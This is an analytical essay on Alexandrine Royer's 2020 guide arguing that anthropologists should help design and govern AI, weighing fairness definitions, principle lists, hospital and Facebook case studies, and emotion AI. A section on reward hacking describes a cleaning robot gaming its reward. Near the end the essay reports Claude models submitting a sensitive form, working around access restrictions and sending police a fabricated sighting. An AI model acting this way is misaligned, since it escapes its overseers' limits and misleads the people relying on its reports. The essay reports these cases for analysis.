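# Alexandrine Royer's case for social scientists in AI ethics and AI development

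## Royer, her 2020 guide and the shape of her argument

Alexandrine Royer is a social anthropologist who argues that engineers cannot make artificial intelligence ethical by themselves. She made this case in *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020), a survey for social scientists who knew little about AI. Her thesis is that AI systems carry the habits and assumptions of the people who build and use them. Because anthropologists and other social scientists study these habits and assumptions, she concludes that they should help design and govern AI systems.

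The guide belongs to AI ethics, a field that grew quickly in the years before 2020. Banks, courts and employers had begun to rely on algorithms to judge loan applicants, defendants and job candidates, and researchers kept finding that the results were worse for some groups than for others. Two remedies were already available. Computer scientists such as Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth were designing algorithms that satisfy a formal definition of a value such as privacy or fairness. Governments and other bodies were drawing up principle lists, which name values AI should respect, such as accountability and transparency, but don't settle how to apply them. Royer does not object to either remedy, but she thinks both leave much of the work undone.

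When the guide came out, Royer was educational program manager at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit that Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded in 2018. The institute describes its purpose on its *About* page as "democratizing AI ethics literacy". In practice this means publishing for people outside the field, and Royer's primer for social scientists fits that aim. The institute also produces a fortnightly newsletter with more than 15,000 subscribers, a plain-language dictionary of AI terms and a series of reports on the state of AI ethics, and it takes part in public consultations on AI policy.

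Royer is trained in anthropology, the discipline she recommends. She has a bachelor's degree in history and anthropology from McGill University and a master's and doctorate in social anthropology from Cambridge, according to the University of Cambridge's profile *Dr Alexandrine Royer*. She did the fifteen months of fieldwork for her doctoral thesis, among technology start-ups in Kigali, Rwanda, after the guide.

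### The guide

MAIEI released the guide on its website on 29 August 2020, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv that October. Royer wrote it for social scientists. She says in the introduction that they find it hard to keep up with technical change and that many do not know the jargon, so the guide introduces them to AI ethics and summarizes what anthropologists have said about AI.

In the first half of the guide, Royer explains what computer scientists can and cannot do about privacy, fairness and users who game a system. She then discusses the unreliability of some published results in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data), the lists of principles, and the conduct of the large technology companies. The second half is about anthropology. Royer starts with the people who build AI and their assumptions, then turns to how technology and culture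 change each other, how values differ between countries, and how gains and losses are divided between rich countries and poor ones. She ends with labour and medicine, where she thinks close observation has most to offer.

In the opening pages, Royer discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on past CVs, which reflected the dominance of men in the industry. The system learned to prefer male candidates, and Amazon scrapped it. Royer stresses that the engineers had not set out to exclude women and that the preference came from the data. She concludes that removing this sort of bias is "not just a technical problem, but a social one too". The case supports her point that the bias had social origins. It is weaker support for the idea that noticing such bias takes a social scientist, because a statistician could have caught it by comparing the scores of men and women. To show that anthropologists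 are needed, Royer needs cases in which that kind of check would have missed something.

Royer's guide is a literature review. She reports no fieldwork of her own in it, and cites books, articles and news stories in more than 150 numbered notes. When she describes how nurses or software engineers behaved, she relies on other people's observations, and the strength of each finding depends on how those observations were made. Her own contribution is the selection of material and the argument she builds from it.

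Royer relies repeatedly on Hagerty and Rubinov's *Global AI Ethics* (2019), which is also a literature review, so some of her material is two steps removed from fieldwork. More than a dozen scholars, several of them anthropologists, did the reading for that review, and Microsoft funded it. (Royer later took part in a research project on disability and technology that Alexa Hagerty co-led.) Her guide also shows some haste, with Kearns misspelled as "Kerns" in the introduction. It is best treated as an overview of the literature, with the original studies consulted for evidence.

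Royer is writing about the AI of 2020. Her examples are mostly systems that sort, rank and predict, such as credit scores, news feeds, search results and dating apps, along with voice assistants and robots. She does not discuss chatbots that write fluent prose on any subject, but anthropologists have since asked the same questions about them. In *Artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of AI, Cearns (2026) discusses why people tend to believe a language model that answers with authority. Much like Royer, Cearns treats algorithms as shaped by human decisions.

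Royer's shorter writings add detail to parts of her case. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research Summaries* page lists her summaries of a study of AI in clinical care (November 2020) and a study of facial recognition in the workplace (January 2021). In December 2020 she also summarised for the institute an article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on AI and the demand for labour, and three more of her summaries are in *The State of AI Ethics Report, April 2021*. She also wrote two articles for the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington. *The urgent need for regulating global ghost work* is about the hidden and usually low-paid human labour behind seemingly automatic systems. *The wellness industry's risky embrace of AI-driven mental health care* is about companies that sell emotion-reading software as treatment before the science supports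 it. She asks for government regulation in both articles but does not ask for social scientists on design teams, so the guide remains the main source for that proposal.

### Anthropology, ethnography and sociotechnical systems

Several disciplines could claim to study human beings in all their variety. The anthropologist Danilyn Rutherford says that anthropology differs by trading breadth for depth. In SAPIENS's *What Is Anthropology?* she contrasts her colleagues with a psychologist who surveys hundreds of people to learn about the human mind in general. Anthropologists study a few particular people intensively and emphasize the circumstances that shape what those people do. Royer adds that anthropologists look at their own society as though it were foreign, a habit she traces to the discipline's founders. Applied to AI, that means studying a software company as one might study a village,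 with its own customs, ranks and unspoken rules.

Ethnography is the main method. The researcher spends a long time, often a year or more, among the people she wants to understand, joins in what they do as far as they let her, and usually interviews them as well. Howell (2018), in *Ethnography*, explains that this is mainly because what people say they do is often very different from what they do, and only long acquaintance reveals the difference. In AI ethics, a company's published commitment to fairness and an engineer's answer in an interview are both statements of what people say they do. Royer finds the same difference between what technology executives say and what they do.

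Anthropologists have argued about the method's drawbacks for decades. Howell recounts a late twentieth-century dispute in which critics held that fieldwork is personal and idiosyncratic, and that the observer's training and personality colour the findings. Studying one place in depth also limits what a researcher can infer about others. A researcher who has spent a year in one hospital can explain in detail why the staff there stopped using a piece of software, but she cannot say from that alone how many other hospitals have done the same.

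A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and habits that make it work. For example, in the 1960s Sri Lanka began a scheme to settle peasants along the Mahaweli Ganga river and irrigate their fields by gravity. Settlers near the top of the system took too much water, and those at the bottom had too little. The slope and the channels explain part of this, but Cearns, drawing on a 1988 study by Pfaffenberger, also points to the lack of the water-sharing procedures that people in the area had long since established. Someone who examined only the engineering would have missed this second cause and might have tried to solve the problem with more construction.

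The same view applies to a program that scores loan applications. The system includes the code, the manager who chose what the program should predict, the clerk who may or may not feel free to overrule it, and the applicants, once they have worked out which answers raise their scores. Royer takes the idea from social scientists, including Hagerty and Rubinov, who call AI a "technosocial" system and mean much the same thing.

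Engineers and officials now use this language too. *The Missing Variable* (2025), by risk researchers, defines a socio-technical system by the interdependence of its social and technical elements, and counts operators, organisational structures and work processes among its parts. NIST, the United States government's standards agency, calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature" in its framework for managing AI risk. Royer therefore has wide agreement on her starting point, but someone can agree that an AI system has a social side without accepting her view of who should study it or how much say those people should have.

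### The argument in four premises

Royer does not number her steps, so the list below reconstructs her argument from claims in different parts of the guide, ordered to show how they support one another.

1. Values such as fairness are contested, so anyone who writes them into code is making a social choice.
2. Principle lists name values without settling what people should do in practice.
3. Harms also arise from the people who build and use a system and from the setting it enters, and fieldwork can reveal them.
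4. Technology companies should not settle these matters alone.

Therefore social scientists should take part in the design and governance of AI.

Royer's claims about contested values and principle lists prepare for the rest of her argument. She denies that mathematics can prove which definition of fairness is right, or that a list of principles can tell a hospital or a bank exactly what to do, so the work can't simply be left to engineers and compliance officers. She argues that somebody still has to exercise judgement, and that at present this often falls to a data scientist who has no particular authority to decide for everyone else.

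Royer distrusts the technology companies, so she would not leave them to fill the gap with their own judgement. But her distrust is not a reason to choose anthropologists instead. She says lawmakers, ethicists, community organisations and the wider public should decide what socially aware algorithms do. A reader could accept everything she says about values, principles and companies and conclude that the remedy is better legislation.

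Royer brings social scientists into her argument through the claim about hidden harms, where she moves from who should choose to what the choosers need to know. If a system can pass its tests and still do damage because of how its designers think, or because of the routines of the place where it is used, then someone has to observe those designers and places, and ethnographers have a method for doing so. This premise needs evidence the most, in the form of real cases where observers on the spot found what a check of the code or the output would have missed, and found it early enough for someone to act. A study that explains a failure three years later may be excellent anthropology but give the team that built the system little more than a warning for next time.

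Royer's conclusion is less specific than her premises. To "take part" in design and governance might mean advising a team of engineers, auditing a finished product, or voting on whether a public agency buys it. These roles need different justifications, because an adviser needs only useful knowledge, while someone with a vote needs some claim to authority over the people the decision affects. Royer variously describes social scientists as helping, identifying problems and monitoring, and does not settle on one arrangement. She is clearer about whom they should work with. In her closing pages she calls on computer scientists, social scientists, governments and policymakers to work together, and she never proposes that anthropologists take over the engineers' job.

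## Why better algorithms and lists of principles are not enough

Royer's discussion of contested values is mainly a reply to Kearns and Roth, who teach computer science at the University of Pennsylvania. In their book *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), they argue that when an algorithm discriminates or exposes private information, its designers can often fix the algorithm itself. Royer agrees, but she doubts that this settles what the fixed algorithm ought to do.

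### What Kearns and Roth propose

A bank that uses machine learning to decide on loans has a program search the records of past borrowers for the model that best predicts who repaid, instead of writing the lending rules itself. The program puts accuracy first because the bank gave it no other goal. Kearns (2019) shows how this can go wrong with an invented college in *The Ethical Algorithm*, a lecture on the book of the same name. The college's minority applicants are slightly better prepared than the rest but have lower test scores, because they cannot pay for coaching or repeat attempts. They are so few that their results have almost no effect on which single cut-off is most accurate, and the college rejects every qualified minority applicant. Deleting race from the data does not help, because the college would have to know an applicant's group to interpret the scores correctly.

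Kearns and Roth would have the designer choose which groups to protect, decide what counts as harm to them, and add a limit on that harm to the program's instructions. For a lender, the harm might be refusing applicants who would have repaid. The program then looks for the model with the fewest mistakes among those where the share of such applicants refused differs between two groups by at most, say, one percentage point. A tighter limit usually means more mistakes overall. By trying different limits, the designer can draw a curve showing how much accuracy is lost at each degree of equality.

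Kearns and Roth start with the code because it is quicker to change. Laws and regulations take a long time, Kearns said in the lecture, while companies such as Google and Facebook could improve their algorithms immediately. In Scientific American's *Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help*, he and Roth add that no number of regulators could check online advertising for discrimination in real time. They do not want software to replace law. Kearns told the business journal Knowledge at Wharton that legal remedies are "necessary". In Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, he and Roth ask that regulators get direct access to companies' models to test them continuously for bias, instead of fining companies after the damage is done.

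Royer answers that "it is up to society to define what these quantifiable values will be". Privacy, for example, has more than one definition, and Kearns and Roth consider differential privacy the most successful. It requires the published result of a calculation to be almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data, which designers achieve by adding random noise. Royer quotes Kearns and Roth's own point that this does not protect secrets contained in many people's combined data. When the fitness company Strava published maps of where its users exercised, soldiers' jogging routes revealed undisclosed military bases. Hiding any one soldier's record would not have prevented this. An army and a private jogger want different things from "privacy", so a designer who chooses one definition also chooses whose needs to meet.

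### A loan example

People disagree about the definition of fairness itself. In an invented example, which comes from neither Royer nor Kearns and Roth, a bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. With a perfect predictor, the bank approves exactly those 120 people. It makes no errors, but it approves 80 per cent of A and only 40 per cent of B.

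Under statistical parity, a fair bank approves both groups at the same rate, so here it must approve the same number, *n*, from each. Suppose *n* is between 40 and 80. In group A, the bank approves *n* of the 80 reliable applicants and refuses the other 80 − *n*. In group B, it approves all 40 reliable applicants and *n* − 40 who will default. It therefore makes (80 − *n*) + (*n* − 40) = 40 errors for any *n* in that range. If *n* is below 40 or above 80, it makes more.

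| Approvals in each group | Reliable A applicants refused | Loans to B applicants who default | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

An engineer who only wants to minimise errors has no reason to prefer one row to another, but the people involved do. At 40 approvals, the bank turns away half of the reliable applicants in A. At 80, it turns away nobody who would repay, but half of its borrowers in B default, which costs the bank money and may leave those borrowers worse off than a refusal would have. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will want the first row. Someone who believes that B is poor because banks long refused it credit may want the last row. In Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), the transcript of a public discussion, Kearns describes the argument that lending to such a neighbourhood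 for a while might improve its fortunes and make it a good risk.

The bank could also give up statistical parity and aim to refuse reliable applicants at the same rate in both groups. The perfect predictor already meets this standard because it refuses no reliable applicants. Its decisions are therefore fair by this definition but unfair by statistical parity, and calculation cannot settle which definition the bank should use.

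Because real predictors make mistakes, more definitions of fairness conflict. Roth gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk far more often than white people. The program's maker replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Researchers then proved that, in general, no tool can meet both standards.

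Correcting some unfair results requires no such choice. At the Brookings discussion, Roth said that researchers like himself may talk about trade-offs too much. He gave the example of a health company that wanted to find the patients most in need of extra care but had no data on their future health, so it predicted their medical costs instead. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated their needs. Better data would have made the program both fairer and more accurate, although Kearns added that the company would have had to pay to collect it. Royer's premise, strong where people disagree about which errors matter most, is weaker where designers have measured the wrong thing.

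### How far Kearns and Roth would disagree

Royer, Kearns and Roth would mostly agree about who should choose the definition. Kearns placed that choice "firmly in the human domain" at the Brookings event, and in his lecture he called the curve of options the point "where science has to stop and policy has to start". In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, Kearns and Roth call the balance between privacy and accuracy "a policy decision that has no universal answer". Royer cites their book repeatedly in these pages of the guide, and her first premise is a conclusion they share.

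Royer's main disagreement with Kearns and Roth is about what should happen before lawmakers act. If companies improve their algorithms now, they pick the row in the table. Kearns and Roth accept this in Scientific American, where they expect "executives, companies and scientists" to make the difficult choices. Royer distrusts the companies and does not want them to design these algorithms without input and monitoring from the rest of society. But a bank that waits for lawmakers keeps lending with a model that has no limit on unfairness. A provisional limit seems better, provided the bank publishes it and lawmakers can overrule it.

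Roth also hopes for long collaboration between legal scholars, regulators and computer scientists, and he and Kearns want regulators to hire more staff trained in AI and statistics. Neither proposal includes social scientists, even though Kearns grants that they thought about fairness long before computer scientists did. Kearns and Roth concede that research on fairness tends to focus "myopically" on isolated problems, when unfairness usually arises in the larger sociotechnical system. They recommend studying that system with game theory, the mathematics of how self-interested people respond to one another. Royer reports the idea with approval. One of her examples is a navigation app that sends some drivers on a longer route so that the average journey is shorter. However, a game theorist starts by assuming what the drivers want, and somebody still has to find out whether that assumption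 is true.

### Reward hacking

Even when everyone agrees on a goal, designers can fail to write it down correctly. Royer illustrates this with a cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it can disable its own vision instead of cleaning. If they reward it for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, as a stand-in for work done, it can pour the fluid away. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward without doing the intended task.

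Royer moves directly from the robot to a lending program that learns to favour white applicants. In both cases the designers' formula contains only part of what they wanted, but the robot fails at its task, while the lending program may predict repayment quite accurately and still do a kind of harm that nobody thought to forbid. Nobody disputes that the room should be clean, so the robot example doesn't show that values are contested, and its engineers can look for a better reward without consulting an anthropologist. The example supports the narrower claim that designers cannot foresee everything a system will do and that someone has to watch it in use.

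People who fear that AI could destroy humanity often start from the same problem and imagine a far more capable system that pursues a badly specified goal and that nobody can stop. Royer does not take the problem that far. Early in the guide she says that Stephen Hawking "infamously prophesied" the end of humanity, and her last sentence sets anthropology against this "techno-dystopian view", but she never argues against it. She does quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called the machine learning systems of the time "really stupid", but he has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe.

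### Software that reads emotions

In 2021 Royer applied her reasoning about values to emotions in a summary of *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems*, a paper by Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey, published in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4*. Stark and Hoey explain that scholars disagree about whether an emotion is a felt experience, a judgement about something in the world, or a motive to act. A programmer has to choose a definition, and most commercial systems rely on Basic Emotion Theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed in the 1970s. It holds that each basic emotion has bodily signals that people everywhere can recognise. Critics consider the theory crude, but it suits engineers because a camera can record a frown and a wristband can record a pulse.

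Royer also draws an objection from her own discipline, where decades of ethnography have found that emotions are culturally specific. She also worries that people will gradually adjust their emotional responses to fit what the software treats as normal. The case for anthropology is stronger for emotion than for lending. Whether a frown means anger in a particular place is largely a question of fact, and someone who has lived there for a year may well know the answer, whereas observation can't show whether a bank should approve 40 applicants or 80.

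In her Brookings article on mental-health apps, Royer examines the sale of such software as treatment. A racing heart is an ambiguous sign of emotion, since fear, excitement or caffeine can cause it. She also cites research by Lauren Rhue, who found that two leading systems gave Black basketball players more negative emotional scores than white ones. American regulators nevertheless classed most health apps as "minimal risk" and reviewed very few. Royer fears that people who cannot afford a therapist will have to make do with an app of uncertain quality. Some of the faults she lists have nothing to do with theories of emotion. In a survey of 69 apps for depression, researchers found six with inaccurate information about suicide hotlines, which a phone call could have revealed. Users had reportedly downloaded apps with such errors more than two million times.

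Later evidence is mixed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* repeats the worry about second-class care and notes that nobody has systematically evaluated a large deployment for whether it treats different groups equitably. In the same publication, Alison Darcy of Woebot, a therapy chatbot that Royer mentions, points to eighteen randomised trials by her team. In one analysis, the users whose symptoms fell fastest were more likely to be younger, uninsured Black men. This finding is a reason not to assume that such apps fail the people with least access to care. But it comes from the app's maker, and a comparison among users cannot show how they would have fared with a therapist. It is also weak evidence about emotion detection, since an app may help through well-chosen exercises even if it detects moods poorly.

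European legislators have acted on doubts like Royer's. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In the preamble, the legislators say that these systems have a weak scientific basis and that emotional expression varies between cultures and situations. Royer had made both points, but so had psychologists, so the legislators may not have taken them from her. The ban does not cover an app that someone downloads at home to manage stress.

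### From principles to law

In the guide's only paragraph on principle lists, Royer reports a review by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which compared 36 documents from around the world and found eight shared themes. AI systems should respect privacy, be safe, treat people fairly and work in ways that people can inspect and understand. Humans should stay in control of them and answer for the harm they do. The professionals who build them should act responsibly, and the technology should serve human values.

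Royer calls these principles "starting points" and wants civil society to work out how to apply them in law, professional procedures and everyday routines. The loan example supports this modest claim, since a bank that endorses all eight themes still does not know whether to approve 40 applicants from each group or 80, or whether to equalise approvals at all.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, is much harsher. He compared 21 guidelines and asked whether they influence decisions in AI. He answered, "No, most often not." He argues that ethics has no strong means of enforcement and that companies use guidelines to suggest to legislators that specific laws are unnecessary. This is a theoretical judgement about the industry, and he did not measure what companies did before and after adopting guidelines.

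Hagendorff's count of topics is firmer evidence. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in 17 of the 21 guidelines, and he observes that the most common topics are those for which engineers have or could develop technical fixes. Only two guidelines cover cultural differences, and only one covers hidden costs such as low-paid data labelling. Royer treats both subjects at length. If Hagendorff is right, the lists share some of the limits of better algorithms, because the people who wrote them concentrated on problems that engineers already knew how to state.

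There is still a good defence of the lists as starting points, which is how Royer describes them. Legislators can agree on a law more easily once they share a vocabulary and a rough idea of what they want to protect. In 2019 a group of experts working for the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Royer cites as a step towards regulation. The AI Act, which followed in 2024, refers to the guidelines in its preamble and makes several of their themes, including human oversight, transparency and robustness, legal requirements for high-risk systems. This counts against Hagendorff's fear that such documents would prevent binding law, although it does not prove that the guidelines produced the Act.

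Only some of these principles are legally binding so far. The Act's bans took effect first, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that assess creditworthiness, take effect later. In the United States, NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary.

The European duties will not settle the loan example either. Under the Act, the makers of a high-risk system must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but they can choose among statistical definitions of fairness. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and override its output. Whether a loan officer ever does so will depend on how many applications she has to clear in a day and how her manager treats people who disagree with the score.

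## What fieldwork shows about how AI systems are built and used

Royer's third premise is that fieldwork, such as sitting beside a loan officer for a few weeks, uncovers harms that nobody can see in the code or the output. She expects social scientists to supply knowledge about the people who build AI, the workplaces that adopt it, what words mean in a particular place, and how rich and poor countries share the gains and losses. Her evidence is best for workplaces. For poor countries, much of the evidence comes from journalists, surveys and the workers themselves.

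### The people who build AI

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied engineers who gathered specialists' knowledge and put it into expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. According to Royer, Forsythe reported in 1993 that many of these engineers were white, middle-class Western men, and that the knowledge they put in reflected their own interests and perspectives.

Testing a program may not reveal whose knowledge it leaves out. Suppose an engineer building a diagnostic program asks a senior doctor how to diagnose an illness but never thinks to ask the nurses. If he then tests the program by checking whether it agrees with the doctor, it will pass. An observer in the room could have noticed that he hadn't consulted the nurses.

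Royer sometimes infers too much from who the engineers are. She says the shortage of women in the industry makes it clear why most voice assistants sound female. But a company might have picked the voice because customers liked it in trials. To know the reason, a researcher would have to learn how the company made the decision.

Nick Seaver, an anthropologist at Tufts University, did this kind of research among people who build music-recommendation software, though it took him years to gain access. He recalls in the Society for Cultural Anthropology's podcast *Anthropology and Algorithms* that one company refused his formal request but later let him in because someone he knew from conferences invited him. He told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that he interviewed some of the same people over several years and eventually spent three months as an intern at a firm he calls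 Whisper.

Seaver found people involved at every stage of the program that chose Whisper's songs. Engineers adjusted it to their own taste, colleagues listened and commented, and users' responses affected which playlists the company promoted. Someone who read only the code would see the settings but not the reasons for them. On the podcast, Seaver points out that Facebook could sort its news feed alphabetically. The feed would still be algorithmic, so the word "algorithm" does not explain why Facebook prefers its current feed.

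Seaver's fieldwork is good evidence that builders' ideas shape what they build, but weaker evidence about harm, because he mainly wanted to understand how the work makes sense to the people who do it.

### Two hospital tools

The guide's most instructive case is the urinary-infection kiosk, which looked like a cash machine and asked women about their symptoms. If the infection seemed simple, the kiosk printed a recommendation so that a clinician could quickly prescribe an antibiotic. At a university hospital's urgent care clinic, about half the women who used it qualified for the quick treatment, and nearly all of them were satisfied. The designers then took it to emergency departments. In *A randomized trial of computer kiosk-expedited management of cystitis*, Stein, Navab and colleagues tested it in three of them and found that it cut the median visit from 146 minutes to 89, with no difference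 in how soon patients recovered. Two of the three departments nevertheless gave it up, and a fourth never accepted it.

The kiosk's randomised trial took place in the same emergency departments that gave it up, although Royer describes a device that succeeded in trials and then failed in emergency departments. Of the 624 women who used the kiosk there, 103 qualified for the trial, and the researchers put about half of those in a control group that received ordinary care. This means that about one in twelve of the women the nurses sent to the kiosk had the shorter visit. The trial measured the time those women saved, but not the time nurses spent on the other women or on fixing printer jams.

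*Benefit or burden?* (Ackerman, Tebb and colleagues, 2012) describes how staff saw the kiosk. Sara Ackerman, an anthropologist, observed the departments for 20 hours and conducted 31 interviews with staff and researchers. Nurses told her that the kiosk was a detour and drew attention away from patients whose lives were in danger. Doctors did not want to rely on its diagnosis, and the law required a medical examination anyway. The designers had blamed the low number of referrals on resistance to change, and had tried reminders, gifts and competitions without lasting effect.

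Ackerman saw no patient use the kiosk and interviewed none. Most of her co-authors had designed or run the project and were among her interviewees, a conflict that the paper discloses. Even so, her interviews revealed that each woman who did not qualify felt like extra work to the nurses. A check of the output would have missed this, though anyone with the trial data could see that few women qualified.

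Staff at Duke University's hospital kept a tool running despite similar friction. Royer's *Repairing Innovation* (2020) summarises a study of the same name by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who followed the introduction of Sepsis Watch, a program that estimates which emergency patients are at risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. When it flagged a patient, a nurse from the rapid response team phoned the emergency doctor, who decided whether to begin treatment.

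The nurses, who had not seen these patients, were now telling doctors what to look for, which reversed the usual hierarchy. Some doctors complained that the tool limited their professional discretion. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published the study, the nurses did most of the work of fitting the program into the hospital. Its introduction to a talk with hospital staff describes how the nurses learned when doctors were busy and asked them how they were doing to gauge their mood.

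Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had "dramatically improved the care" of patients with sepsis. The researchers wondered whether the nurses' phone calls had done this by keeping sepsis in the doctors' minds. Neither fieldwork nor a comparison of death rates before and after the launch could separate the effect of the calls from that of the software. But the fieldwork gives hospitals a reason to try the calls without the software, or at least to pay for the nurses' time when they buy the program.

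### Words in Burmese and Portuguese

During the violence against Myanmar's Rohingya minority, Buddhist extremists on Facebook called Muslims "kalar", a word that can roughly mean beans or chickpeas but is also a common slur for people of Indian origin. Royer says Facebook's translation software missed the slur, and she concludes that social scientists can identify such gaps between AI systems and communities. They probably can, but her source is a Reuters report, and any Burmese speaker could have told Facebook what the word meant. The case is a better argument for hiring Burmese-speaking staff and listening to them.

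In Brazil, Facebook translated its "like" button as *curtir*, which is closer to "enjoy". The anthropologists Rodrigo Ochigame and James Holston studied an indigenous group that posted videos of attacks and funerals while trying to regain its land. Hagerty and Rubinov explain in *Global AI Ethics* that many users thought the posts were important but did not want to say that they enjoyed them. Because the posts got few likes, Facebook's software treated them as unpopular and showed them to fewer people.

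A translator would probably have approved *curtir*, and an engineer would have seen the ranking program working as designed. The researchers found the problem by following the posts from the activists to their audience. But people who read Facebook in English may also hesitate to "like" a post about a funeral, so someone would have to compare similar posts in both languages to know how much harm the Portuguese word did.

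Later evidence suggests that language problems persisted. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite a leaked Facebook document showing that software meant to detect terrorist content wrongly flagged or removed nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. A fieldworker could help explain which expressions the software misclassified and what people stopped posting as a result.

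### Debt and ghost work

Royer cites *Global AI Ethics*, by Hagerty and Rubinov, on AI's effects across the world. Their team reviewed more than 800 academic works on five regions, in over a dozen languages, and concluded that AI would probably affect societies very differently and often deepen inequality. They also found that hardly anyone had systematically studied the social effects of AI anywhere, so they drew many of their conclusions from similar technologies, such as mobile phones, social media and surveillance cameras. The review is therefore a reasonable guide to where researchers should look, but weak evidence about AI itself.

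One case is Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, which had enrolled 92 per cent of a population of 1.34 billion by 2018. Even a 2 per cent error rate would affect about 25 million people. Critics link problems with the scheme to lost food rations and several deaths from starvation.

In Kenya, lending apps gave poor people quick loans that banks had not offered them. Royer, drawing on Abeba Birhane, Rumman Chowdhury and others, says that many borrowers are now permanently in debt. Kenyans used to borrow from relatives and acquaintances, with whom they could renegotiate the terms, but the apps do not allow this. A lender could satisfy any of the definitions of fairness in the loan example and still do this kind of harm, because those definitions compare groups of applicants and do not cover how a loan affects a borrower's life. Royer gives no figure for how many borrowers are permanently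 in debt, and she does not compare them with similar Kenyans who never used the apps.

Royer's Brookings article on ghost work describes Africans who label data and moderate content for foreign companies. Clients can cancel a job without notice or withhold pay, and some platforms take a screenshot of a worker's screen every ten minutes. Some workers hide their location because clients offer Africans worse terms. When these workers decide whether a post is hateful, they influence what other people see and what the software learns.

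By 2025 this workforce was large and had begun to organise. Du and Okolo report a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data workers, and the width of that range shows how poorly they have been counted. A survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks and post-traumatic stress. Moderators have formed unions in Africa and across borders, and a Kenyan court has allowed a lawsuit over mass layoffs.

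Royer's complaint about the workers' treatment has held up well, but it does little to support putting social scientists on design teams, because the workers already knew without an ethnographer's help that a client had withheld their wages. Du and Okolo want companies to use data workers' knowledge of local languages and customs, which might have helped them notice the problem with "kalar" sooner.

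### Could fieldworkers have predicted these failures?

Most of Royer's cases do not support her claim that anthropology can "help predict the areas in which AI systems are likely to wreak havoc". Ackerman joined the kiosk team in the last month of the project, and Ochigame and Holston explained a problem the activists already had.

Forsythe wrote in 1993 that people whose knowledge did not count as expertise were "likely to find their voices muted" as the world relied more on intelligent machines. Royer remarks that data scientists took nearly thirty years to recognise the pattern. Forsythe's forecast was broadly right, but she named no system or date, so it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong.

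Staff at the hospital that refused the kiosk foresaw its problems. They asked where it would stand, how it would protect privacy, who would send patients to it and what the triage nurses would do. The researchers considered these objections irrational, according to Ackerman and colleagues, but similar questions mattered at all four hospitals. An anthropologist on the team from the start might have persuaded the designers to listen.

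She might also have predicted too much failure. Nurses at the one hospital that kept the kiosk criticised it too, but they continued to send patients to it because they wanted to support research. A prediction of failure there based on their complaints would have been wrong.

A fair test would count such false alarms. Suppose researchers pick 40 hospital tools that are about to launch. An ethnographer spends two weeks with the staff who will use each tool, then records how likely they are to abandon it within a year, and why. An engineer makes the same forecast from the technical results, and a third person makes one from a questionnaire sent to the nurses. A year later, a referee who does not know who made which forecast scores them all. If staff have abandoned 30 of the 40 tools, someone who predicted failure every time would have been right in 75 per cent of cases. The ethnographer has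 to do better than that, and better than the questionnaire, which costs much less.

The forecasts would have to stay sealed for the year, because a team that read a good warning might fix the fault and make the warning look false. It would be unethical to seal a warning that patients were in danger, so the test would work better for forecasts of wasted time and abandoned software than for forecasts of the gravest harms. Seaver claims less than Royer does. He says on the Society for Cultural Anthropology podcast that if critics better understood how engineers think about their work, they might have anticipated some of the engineers' responses to criticism.

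### Looking for the human

Royer follows Seaver in arguing that there is a human behind every algorithmic decision. If you cannot see one, Seaver writes, you need to "look for a bigger loop". Royer also follows him in saying that algorithms have "no wicked autonomy", and that when one goes wrong we must examine the team that built it. This approach works well for Whisper, where an engineer could hear a bad playlist and change the settings.

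Fieldwork is less effective for studying AI that acts by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

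A defender of Seaver could reply that people at Anthropic chose how to train the models, gave them access to live websites and set the test conditions. The company later restricted some of that access, which fits his view that these systems change when people decide to change them. This is a good account of who is responsible, but it doesn't explain why a model invented a sighting that nobody at the company intended it to report. An ethnographer could interview every engineer there and still not find out, because the engineers may not know either.

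Seaver's claim is also hard to refute, since one can always define the loop more broadly until it includes a person. Iyad Rahwan's work, which Royer's guide discusses, is more useful in such cases. He studies the behaviour of machines directly because their code does not reliably show what they will do. Researchers need experiments on the model as well as interviews with the people who made it.

### Respecting local values

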